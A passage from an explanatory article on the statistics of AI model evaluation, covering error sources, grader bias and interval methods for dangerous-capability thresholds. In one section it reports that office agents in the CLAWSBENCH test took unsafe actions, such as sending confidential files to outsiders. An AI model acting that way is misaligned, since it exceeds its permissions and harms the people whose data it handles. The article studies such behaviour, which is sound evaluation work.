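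Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever changed its answer between the seven runs. Two people who each tried one of the 100 items would disagree about 11% of the time (2 × 0.94 × 0.06), nearly always because they had chosen different items. On Jo's six prompts, the item contributed nothing to the disagreement because everyone used the same one. Each breakdown applies only to the conditions that the researchers varied.

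The last column of the table shows why right answers to these questions can mislead. "Drive" is correct both for a model that takes the car's location into account and for one that always recommends driving. If the question were about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, only the first model would change its answer. As with the GPT-4 test that contained only prime numbers, questions that all have the same kind of right answer cannot show whether a model has the ability or just a habit of giving that answer. Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models on questions with the requirement, but fourth when Li and colleagues scored the versions with and without it together.

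A different choice of items makes newer models look much worse. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by prices, times and distances. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%. But Wu and colleagues kept requests that had made strong models fail, and they used both of these models in that selection. They state that the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. If one person cited the 54.8% and another cited Li and colleagues' 100% for the slightly older Opus 4.6, their disagreement would come far more from the items than from the models.

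Results on the original question were also mixed for models from spring 2026. In May, chorrocks tried a version with a distance of 100 feet in consumer chat apps, with one run per setting (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). Opus 4.7 passed when it could decide how long to think. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 passed with thinking on and failed with it off, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. With thinking off, all four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word. If that answer comes from one shared source, as chorrocks suspects, the four failures count as one observation.

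Some of the comparisons in that study changed two things at once. GPT-5.2 with thinking off failed in OpenAI's app but passed in Microsoft Copilot, and chorrocks attributes this to the software around the model. But the Copilot prompt also included instructions not to search and to use only the model's own reasoning. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, which could be due to an update or just to variation between runs.

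Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, an undated later poll, got the right answer from all six models, including GPT-5.4. But one of its options was "take my car", which nearly gives the answer away. Sonar Pro's reply mentioned the "AI car wash test" and named models that pass it, so it drew on coverage of the test as well as on the question. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted by IBM Think, says the puzzle no longer works because it has "been learned", but the failures in May show that not every model had learned it by then. Because the puzzle is well known, a model that passes may have seen the answer, and this makes the item less useful with each new release. A better test of a current model's common sense would use new questions of the same type, in pairs like those of Li and colleagues.

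### When both sides accept the outputs

More testing could settle much of the car wash argument, since the two sides were often looking at different prompts and products. Some disputes continue after everyone has seen the same results. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers tested the models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

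The models solved small puzzles well, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not prevent the drop in accuracy. The Apple team took this as evidence that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. The team had run each puzzle 25 times, so an unlucky run could not explain the result.

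Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained errors, but some of its objections were serious. One was that the larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. A tester can fix this faulty-item problem by removing the unsolvable versions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did so in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that models easily solved large river crossings that had a solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks.

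The argument over the Tower of Hanoi is harder to settle. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. The Apple team counted an answer as right only if the model listed a full set of correct moves. Lawsen pointed out that models sometimes said they were cutting the list short to save space, and that they could write a short program to print the whole solution. The limit on output cannot explain the failures at ten disks, because 1,023 moves at roughly ten tokens each take about 10,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Strict scoring may explain more, because a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete all 1,023 moves in only 36% of runs.

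Neither side denies that the models failed to list the moves or that they could write the program. Apple's side argues that a system able to reason should be able to carry out a simple procedure for as many steps as it takes, especially when it has the instructions. Critics reply that writing a correct program shows a better grasp of the puzzle than copying out a thousand moves, and that a sensible person would also choose the program.

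An analyst can treat the list and the program as two fixed conditions and report a pass rate for each, p₁ and p₂. For a large stack of disks, one rate would be near zero and the other near one, so almost all the disagreement would come from the term (p₁ − p₂)². More runs, wordings and puzzles would make both rates more precise but wouldn't show which one measures reasoning. To make progress, the two sides would have to agree on what "reasoning" means, or drop the word and make competing predictions about a task neither has tried.

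## Dividing a fixed budget among items, prompts, runs and graders

A tester with a fixed number of model calls can use each one on a new item, a new wording, another run or another grader. The D-study formula shows which choice lowers the standard error most. The error from a facet's main effect shrinks only when the test includes more levels of that facet, so adding a thousand questions in one wording does not reduce the error from that wording.

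The table compares four ways to allocate 120 calls to one model, using the components from the invented four-item example (0.097 for items, 0.013 for prompts, 0.004 for their interaction and 0.166 for runs).

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 40 items, 1 prompt, 3 runs | 0.13 |
| 120 items, 1 prompt, 1 run | 0.12 |
| 40 items, each in the same 3 prompts | 0.09 |
| 120 items, 12 prompts, 10 items per prompt | 0.06 |

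The last design does best because every call adds a new item, while the wordings rotate. A tester doesn't have to try every item in every wording to average over both. But such data separate the variance components poorly, so the tester needs estimates from a crossed pilot first. A tester comparing two models should give both the same pairs of item and wording.

### When items cost more than runs

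The table treats new items as free, which they seldom are. Suppose an item costs cᵢ to produce and a run costs cᵣ. With one wording, the number of runs per item that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

nᵣ = √((cᵢ/cᵣ) × (σ²ᵣ/σ²ᵢ))

If an item costs $50 and a run costs 50 cents, the cost ratio is 100. When the variance components for items and runs are equal, as in the HumanEval example, 10 runs per item is best. A budget of $5,000 then pays for 90 items and gives a standard error of 3.9 points. With one run per item, the same budget would pay for 99 items, but the standard error would be 5.0 points.

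When plenty of items already exist, cᵢ is close to zero and one run per item is best. For a paired comparison of two models, the model-by-item interaction replaces the item component. In the HumanEval example, the interaction was 0.02 and the item component was 0.125, so the best number of runs per item rises from 10 to 25.

### Graders as another facet

Essays, advice and other open-ended answers need a person or a model to mark them. With j for the grader, this adds three main terms to the error variance:

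σ²ⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₚⱼ/(nₚnⱼ)

The first term reflects how strict each grader is in general. The others are interactions, which arise when graders disagree about particular items or respond differently to a wording. Adding graders does not reduce the tested model's run variance if they all mark the same answer, because a lucky answer raises every grader's mark.

Messing measured the grader terms on AILuminate, a test of whether models respond safely to prompts about hazards such as violence. (Messing has received funding from MLCommons, which produces the test.) Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, marked 141 responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the grading instructions and eight runs of each combination.

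Graders accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the mean score from this full design, the item-by-grader interaction for 16.7% and the prompt-by-grader interaction for 12.4%. Prompt wording alone accounted for under 0.5%. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the average mark, but it made some graders stricter and others more lenient.

Compared with one wording and one grader, three wordings and three graders with one run each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design cost 120 times as much as the single-grader version and lowered the standard error by only another 5%. The next table shows error variance relative to the full design, which is set at 100. The grader rows come from the D-study formula, and the totals come from the published cuts in the standard error.

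| | 1 call per response | 9 calls | 120 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | 131 | 44 | 44 |
| Item × grader | 50 | 17 | 17 |
| Prompt × grader | 186 | 21 | 12 |
| Everything else | 59 | 30 | 27 |
| Total error variance | 426 | 111 | 100 |
| Standard error, relative to 1 call | 100% | 51% | 48% |

The 111 extra calls per response achieved little because they only added wordings and runs, while the number of graders stayed at three. Six graders with three wordings would take 18 calls per response and bring the standard error down to about 41%, lower than the 120-call design achieves. This assumes that the new graders would differ from one another as much as the original three did, and three graders are too few to estimate that variation reliably.

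If the claim covers only the verdicts of these three graders, the tester can treat them as fixed, and the safe rate is 94.2% ± 2.8 points. Doubling the number of items would then cut the error variance by 38.7%. If other graders could equally well have been used, the 43.8% of error variance due to graders remains, and doubling the items cuts the total error variance by only about 22%.

More capable graders do not necessarily agree more. When Messing used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as graders, the item-by-grader interaction made up 60.6% of total variance, compared with 23.8% for the original graders. Because these figures are shares of the total, some of the rise could come from a fall in other components.

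The best way to divide the budget may also depend on the scoring method. In a test of political slant, relying on one grader raised the error variance by 23% when graders rated each answer from 1 to 5, but by 101% when they chose between two answers.

Human graders also have habits that carry over from item to item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised the best number of graders from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

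### Why more data can make an interval less accurate

Adding items narrows the usual confidence interval but doesn't reduce the error from using a single grader or prompt wording, so the interval can narrow around a wrong value.

Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Intervals that ignored the grader and prompt should have contained the right value 95% of the time, but the rate fell to 78% as the data grew. Intervals that accounted for both still contained it 95% of the time.

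If the errors follow a bell curve, coverage of 78% means the omitted error is typically about 1.25 times the reported standard error. With a quarter of the data, the reported standard error would double and coverage would rise to about 90%. With four times the data, coverage would fall to about 53%.

How often an ordinary 95% interval misses the average over the wider design depends on the task. For each of 45 combinations of prompt, temperature and model, Messing checked whether the interval contained that average. It did 80% of the time on AILuminate, but only 49% on the 1-to-5 ratings of political slant. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no grader, it did 93% of the time, because wording had little effect on two of the three models tested.

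Sometimes the average over graders is not worth estimating. When Messing's graders had to choose between two answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first one 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. The average was 34%, close to the top of GPT-4o's range and far from the other two graders' ranges. Here the tester has to find out why the graders disagree, because a wider interval would not help.

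### What repeated runs are good for

On MMLU, repeated runs were mostly wasted. In an analysis with all five of Messing's prompt variants, differences between items, including each model's strengths and weaknesses on particular items, accounted for 70% of the variance in a single answer, and runs for only about 20%. When Messing used D-study projections to reallocate the same number of calls, the error against the answer key fell by roughly half.

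There is still a good argument for some repetition. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, point out that estimating a score accurately and estimating how precise that score is can require different observations. Their target is the average over all 4,400 runs from a fixed set of 880 programming tasks, with five planned runs each.

Suppose a tester runs each task once and sees 370 passes, or 42%. Perhaps 370 tasks would pass in all five runs and the rest would always fail, so the five-run score is exactly 42%. Or perhaps every task would pass in two of its five runs, so the five-run score is 40% and the tester was slightly lucky. The tester can't distinguish these cases from one run per task, so a valid interval has to be wide enough for both.

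The tester can tell these cases apart by running some tasks twice. If the tester repeats 220 randomly chosen tasks, the two runs will always agree in the first case but will disagree on about 60% of those tasks in the second. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with one run per task, no interval can be valid for every possible set of outcomes and also become very narrow when repeat runs would all agree. If the tester repeats a fixed share of the tasks and the runs agree, doubling the number of tasks can halve the interval's width, whereas with one run per task it would shrink by only about 29%.

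The method was tested on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, for 16 model configurations. For 15 of the 16, 880 first runs and 220 repeats gave narrower intervals than 1,100 runs picked at random from the full set, and the median reduction was 30.6%. Some of that gain came from covering every task. With the same runs and the same score, counting the disagreements more than halved the median interval width.

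The method did worse in other settings. With agents that had up to two attempts per run, its intervals were narrower than the baseline's in only 6 of 144 conditions. With sequences of up to 1,000 responses, they were narrower in 27 of 528.

Messing's advice differs from that of Cheng and colleagues partly because they are estimating different things. Cheng and colleagues treat the tasks as fixed, so differences between runs are the only source of error and the tester has to measure them. If the claim extends to new tasks, the ordinary confidence interval is valid for one wording and one grader without repeated runs. The tester still needs some repeated runs to plan the next budget or to say how often a model succeeds at the same task twice.

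### Telling a grader's bias from noise

Testers often check a model grader by measuring how well it agrees with people. Low agreement can mean that the grader is erratic or that it is consistently harsher, and these problems need different remedies. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separate the two with a regression that includes the grader as well as the model under test. In simplified form,

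tendency to score high = average + grader + model + grader × model

The regression places each answer on a continuous hidden scale and estimates the cut points between adjacent marks. The grader term measures leniency. The grader-by-model term can reveal self-preference, as when a grader gives higher marks to answers from its own model family. Adding item terms shows whether graders disagree about particular questions. With several human graders and several model graders, the regression can treat them as two groups and estimate the average difference between them.

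In one example from Dubois and colleagues, agreement between human and model graders was below zero. Their regression showed that the humans gave higher marks throughout, and agreement rose substantially once they removed each grader's average leniency. A tester could correct for a consistent shift like that, whereas random disagreement would call for more graders or clearer instructions.

All the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the work, adds that the same approach can handle pass-or-fail marks and counts of mistakes. The software is free to use.

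#### Biases that graders share

A variance component measures how much graders differ, so it cannot reveal an error they all make. If every grader wrongly fails a good answer, the item looks hard in the analysis. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes that graders who agree closely can still share a preference for long answers or for whichever answer comes first.

Messing's graders had a shared bias of this kind. In the pilot for the political-slant test, they chose the second of two answers about 81% of the time. Changing the order of the answers and adjusting for position reduced this to 66%. Swapping the order exposes the bias because a grader that favors one position will choose a different answer after the swap. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger graders, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

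Adding graders helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these mistakes came from using the label "contradiction" too often.

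Repeated votes from one model add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among votes from the same Qwen3 model on one benchmark. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent.

Disagreement among graders still helps show which answers need a human check. Messing compared three model graders with nine people on 50 answers about state institutions. The graders matched the human majority on every answer in the third where their verdicts varied least, but on only 54.6% in the third where they varied most. But the first group had only about 17 answers, too few to rule out mistakes that the graders share. A tester should therefore also have people mark some of the answers on which the graders agree.

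### A pilot in six steps

A small pilot can show where the rest of the budget should go. The sizes below follow Messing's recommendations, except where noted.

1. Define the claim. Decide which items, wordings and graders it covers, which facets are fixed, and how small the standard error has to be.
2. Draw at least 30 items and write at least three equivalent wordings. Kishore's advice to use six to ten is safer if wording may matter. Run every combination five times, which takes 450 calls with three wordings.
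3. If the answers need marking, have at least two graders mark a shared subset. Swap the order of paired answers, and ask people to mark a random sample.
4. Estimate the components with a mixed model. Treat an estimate of zero with caution, because small pilots often miss small components.
5. Put the components and costs into the D-study formula and compare the designs the budget allows. Repeat the comparison with the least certain components halved and doubled. If the best design changes, spend a little more on the pilot.
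6. Run the chosen design, and include every random facet in the final standard error, even one with a single level in the main test.

Messing checked how well a pilot of this kind predicts the error of a larger study. The pilot used 30 items and cost $16 per scoring method, compared with $75 for the full 150-item study. It predicted the error variance to within 5.8% for choices between two answers, but its prediction was 25.5% too low for ratings from 1 to 5. It ranked the main sources of variance correctly in both cases. The pilot's items came from the full study's data, so a pilot with separate items might do worse.

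The published report should give the exact prompts, including any system prompt, along with the model version, provider, date and temperature. It should state the number of items, wordings, runs and graders, how the tester chose them, and which of them the tester treated as random when calculating the interval. It should also give the variance components, which other testers can use to plan their budgets. If models did the grading, the report should include the grading instructions, the graders' versions and the results of the human check.

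## What a small set of dangerous-capability tasks can show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. Measuring one model's capability more precisely mainly requires more items, but new items are especially hard to get in this field.

Only specialists can write a realistic task about virology or software exploits, and someone has to check that the task and its scoring work. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova describe a similar difficulty in building ordinary expert benchmarks. A set of 510 annotated contracts cost an estimated $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians helped to build FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

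Long tasks are also expensive to run. The UK AI Security Institute's summary *HiBayES* reports that solving a single agent task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens. Comparing models with people costs more, since timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours each would take 3,200 hours of their work.

Secrecy also limits the number of tasks. Published tasks can end up in training data, and a published weapons task might help someone do harm, so testers cannot freely share their sets or invite outsiders to add to them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that about 85% of the tasks in its main test are private.

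### How a score meets a threshold

AI companies' safety policies define capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. The simplest threshold is a score. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a threshold of 25% correct answers and ask whether a model scoring 24.9% would be harmless and one scoring 25.1% dangerous. When a score is this close to the threshold, it gives no guidance without a measure of its uncertainty.

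Many real thresholds describe what a model could do. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether a model could replace its research staff, and when it released Claude Opus 5, the company judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for them. Anthropic also scores models on research tasks, but *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report Anthropic published with the model), reports that this earlier model beat the best human results on all of them. The tasks could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one, so the decision rested on a judgment that Anthropic held with less confidence than for any earlier model.

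Applying Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also requires judgment. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A confidence interval captures only part of the uncertainty in such a decision, because it does not measure how well the tasks represent the real threat.

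### Twenty tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 20 tasks, the model's average pass rate is 0.4, and the pass rates of the individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.35. The item component is 0.35², or 0.1225. The total variance of one answer is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which leaves 0.1175 for runs. With nᵣ runs per task, the error variance of the average is

0.1225/20 + 0.1175/(20nᵣ)

| Design | Total runs | 95% interval |
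|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | ±21 points |
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 200 | ±16 points |
| 20 tasks, unlimited runs | – | ±15 points |
| 80 tasks, 1 run each | 80 | ±11 points |

Ten times as many runs narrow the interval by a quarter, while four times as many tasks halve it. None of the 20-task designs could show that this model was below a 50% threshold.

Published safety tests can be about this small. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) gave office agents 24 tasks that tempt them into harmful actions, such as sending confidential files to outsiders, and ran each task five times. These tasks measure unsafe behavior, not dangerous capability, but the statistics are the same. In one harness, the five models best at ordinary office tasks had unsafe-action rates between 7% and 23%. The 95% interval around 23% is about ±8 points if all the variation is between runs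 of the same task, and about ±17 points if the model always behaves the same way on a given task.

Suppose the model fails all 20 tasks. If its pass rate over the universe of tasks is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 14%, so 14% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on p. The evaluator would need 59 tasks without a success to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

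Repeating the same 20 tasks does not lower this bound. If a model always passes 14% of such tasks and always fails the rest, there is a 5% chance that all 20 are tasks it fails, however often the evaluator runs each one.

Near-duplicate tasks also weaken the bound. Five groups of four similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, provide only about as much information as eight independent tasks, which would raise the bound to about 31%.

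### Where the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval for a score p̂ on n tasks is

p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The usual 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested the interval on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

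Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also contained the true value too rarely. If a model fails all 20 tasks, every resample consists of 20 failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The usual formula also gives an interval of zero width, because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every pass rate p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p rather than the score. It therefore has a sensible width even when the score is zero.

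| Passes in 20 tasks | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| 3 | −1% to 31% | 5% to 36% |
| 8 | 19% to 61% | 22% to 61% |

The methods nearly agree at eight passes and differ most near zero, where evaluators hope to find dangerous capabilities. (The upper end for zero passes is 16% instead of 14% mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

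The Bayesian method starts by treating all pass rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then updates on the results. After S passes in n tasks, the pass rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. For zero passes in 20 tasks, this gives an interval of 0.1% to 16%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

The simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution it assumes. But when Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the usual formula. They decline to name a set size above which the usual formula is safe, since the alternatives are as easy to use and work equally well on large sets.

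#### Several runs per task

An evaluator who runs 20 tasks ten times each has 200 results but should not put n = 200 into the Wilson formula, because that would treat repeated runs as new tasks. Bowyer and colleagues studied a similar problem in benchmarks that ask several questions about each passage of text. The standard correction for such groups also failed in small sets. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each group contained the true value as often as they should.

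In that statistical model, the pass rates follow a beta distribution with mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), where a smaller d means larger differences between groups. In the invented 20-task example, d is about 0.96. This makes the distribution U-shaped, so the AI model almost always passes many of the tasks and almost never passes others.

Luettgau and colleagues found the same shape in real data. They ran several models ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. Most tasks had a pass rate of 0 or 1. A statistical model that gave each task its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution, fitted the results better than one without this extra variation.

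### What the prior assumptions contribute

HiBayES, a statistical framework from Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is meant to work even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. It does this through partial pooling, which moves each evaluation's estimate toward the average of related ones. The fewer results an evaluation has, the further its estimate moves.

HiBayES also needs prior assumptions, or priors. In the first published example, the overall average has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log-odds scale. This puts the most likely pass rate at 50% and gives a 95% chance that it lies between 12% and 88%. That prior is reasonable for a general benchmark but poor for a dangerous-capability task that most models fail.

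The choice of prior matters a great deal with only 20 results. The table shows what each prior implies after 20 failures, with no pooling.

| Prior for the pass rate | Middle estimate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 3% | 13% |
| Normal(0, 1) on the log-odds scale | 10% | 22% |

An evaluator with a 20% threshold would clear the model under the first prior but not the second, even though the data are the same.

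The prior for differences between domains, such as coding and reasoning, can matter even more. In the published example it has a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 percentage points near a pass rate of 50%. Suppose that domains really do differ by this much, and that the average over related domains is already well known. Twenty results with a 40% pass rate have a standard error of 0.46 on the log-odds scale, so their weight in the estimate is

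0.1²/(0.1² + 0.46²) ≈ 5%

The other 95% comes from the related domains. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, and in their example the data outweighed them. With 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers, the estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, a far larger difference than expected under the prior. Twenty tasks could not have moved the estimates that far.

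Pooling helps when the related evaluations are alike. But if a model is weak at general biology and unusually good at one dangerous laboratory procedure, pooling will lower the estimate for the procedure and could hide the danger. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating the prior at least lets other researchers criticize it, and they advise simulating data from the prior to see whether it makes sense. With so few tasks, an evaluator should also report how the conclusion changes under a different reasonable prior.

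### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement shows how much can depend on a few long tasks. METR has AI agents attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model it then fits the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

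METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Models typically made eight attempts at each task.

To calculate an interval, METR draws at random with replacement from about 80 families of similar tasks, then from the tasks within those families, then from the attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each resampled dataset, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. The interval therefore accounts for variation between tasks as well as between attempts, unlike the intervals in OpenAI's system cards, which are calculated by resampling only the attempts.

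| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |

The first three rows date from January 2026, before METR corrected an error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of what it could not do. Understanding AI quotes David Rein, also of METR, calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

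A handful of tasks had a large effect on that estimate. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is just noise from the small number of tasks.

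The interval leaves out some other sources of error, including the shape of the curve. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better. The change made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Most such choices kept the estimate inside the interval, though, and METR considers the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty.

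The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

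Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a fixed factor does not add a fixed amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

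These figures apply mainly to software and research tasks. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. No interval calculated from the software tasks could have predicted this, because those tasks don't represent visual ones.

By May 2026 the strongest models had become too capable for the set to measure well, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one,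 models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

### Choosing which error to risk

An evaluator can mistakenly clear a model that has crossed a threshold or hold back one that has not. Suppose the threshold is a true pass rate of 50%. The simplest rule clears any model that scores below 50%. A stricter rule clears a model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true pass rate is below 50%, which requires at most 5 passes in 20 tasks, or 32 in 80. The table shows how often each rule would clear a model, with one run per task.

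| True pass rate | Score below 50%, 20 tasks | Upper bound below 50%, 20 tasks | Upper bound below 50%, 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | more than 99% | 80% | more than 99% |
| 30% | 95% | 42% | 98% |
| 40% | 76% | 13% | 55% |
| 50% | 41% | 2% | 5% |
| 60% | 13% | less than 1% | less than 1% |

With 20 tasks, the simple rule clears one in eight models whose true pass rate is 60%. The stricter rule clears almost none of them, but it also holds back more than half of the models whose true pass rate is only 30%. With 80 tasks, the stricter rule clears nearly all of the 30% models. A developer under the stricter rule therefore has a reason to pay for more tasks, because a safe model is less likely to be cleared with a small set.

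The right rule depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the chance that the model is over the threshold. Clearing it has an expected cost of q times the cost of a miss, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. Holding it back is cheaper when

q > cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its true pass rate is above 50%. If it passes 8 of 20 tasks, a uniform prior gives a 19% chance that it is dangerous. If a miss (clearing a dangerous model) is as bad as a false alarm (holding back a safe one), the evaluator should clear the model. If a miss is ten times as bad, the evaluator should hold back any model with more than a 1/11, or 9%, chance of being dangerous, including this one. Requiring the 95% upper bound on the pass rate to be below the threshold amounts to treating a miss as 19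 times as bad as a false alarm.

The choice of rule can also determine when safeguards begin. Suppose a policy required safeguards at a time horizon of eight hours. If the policy used METR's estimates, Opus 4.6 would have been the first of the four models in the table to need them. If it used the upper ends of the intervals, Opus 4.5 would have needed them two and a half months earlier, and GPT-5 would have been a borderline case because its upper end is exactly eight hours.

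Anthropic has followed a rule of the stricter kind. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, along with virology tasks and probing by experts. The company could not rule out that the model gave the level of help covered by its safety level ASL-3, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards without having to prove that the model had crossed the threshold. More recently, with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

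#### An index for cut scores

Generalizability theory has its own measure for pass-fail decisions. Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed it in 1977 for tests that decide whether students have mastered a subject. With a threshold λ and an average score μ over all the models tested, it becomes

Φ(λ) = (σ²ₘ + (μ − λ)²)/(σ²ₘ + (μ − λ)² + absolute error variance)

The index runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the models differ more from one another or as their average moves away from the threshold. Suppose a group of models averages 20%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between models, a standard error of 10 points and a threshold of 50%. The index is then 0.1125/0.1225, or 0.92. But this is an average over the group, and the true score of a model that scores 48% could easily be on either side of the threshold.

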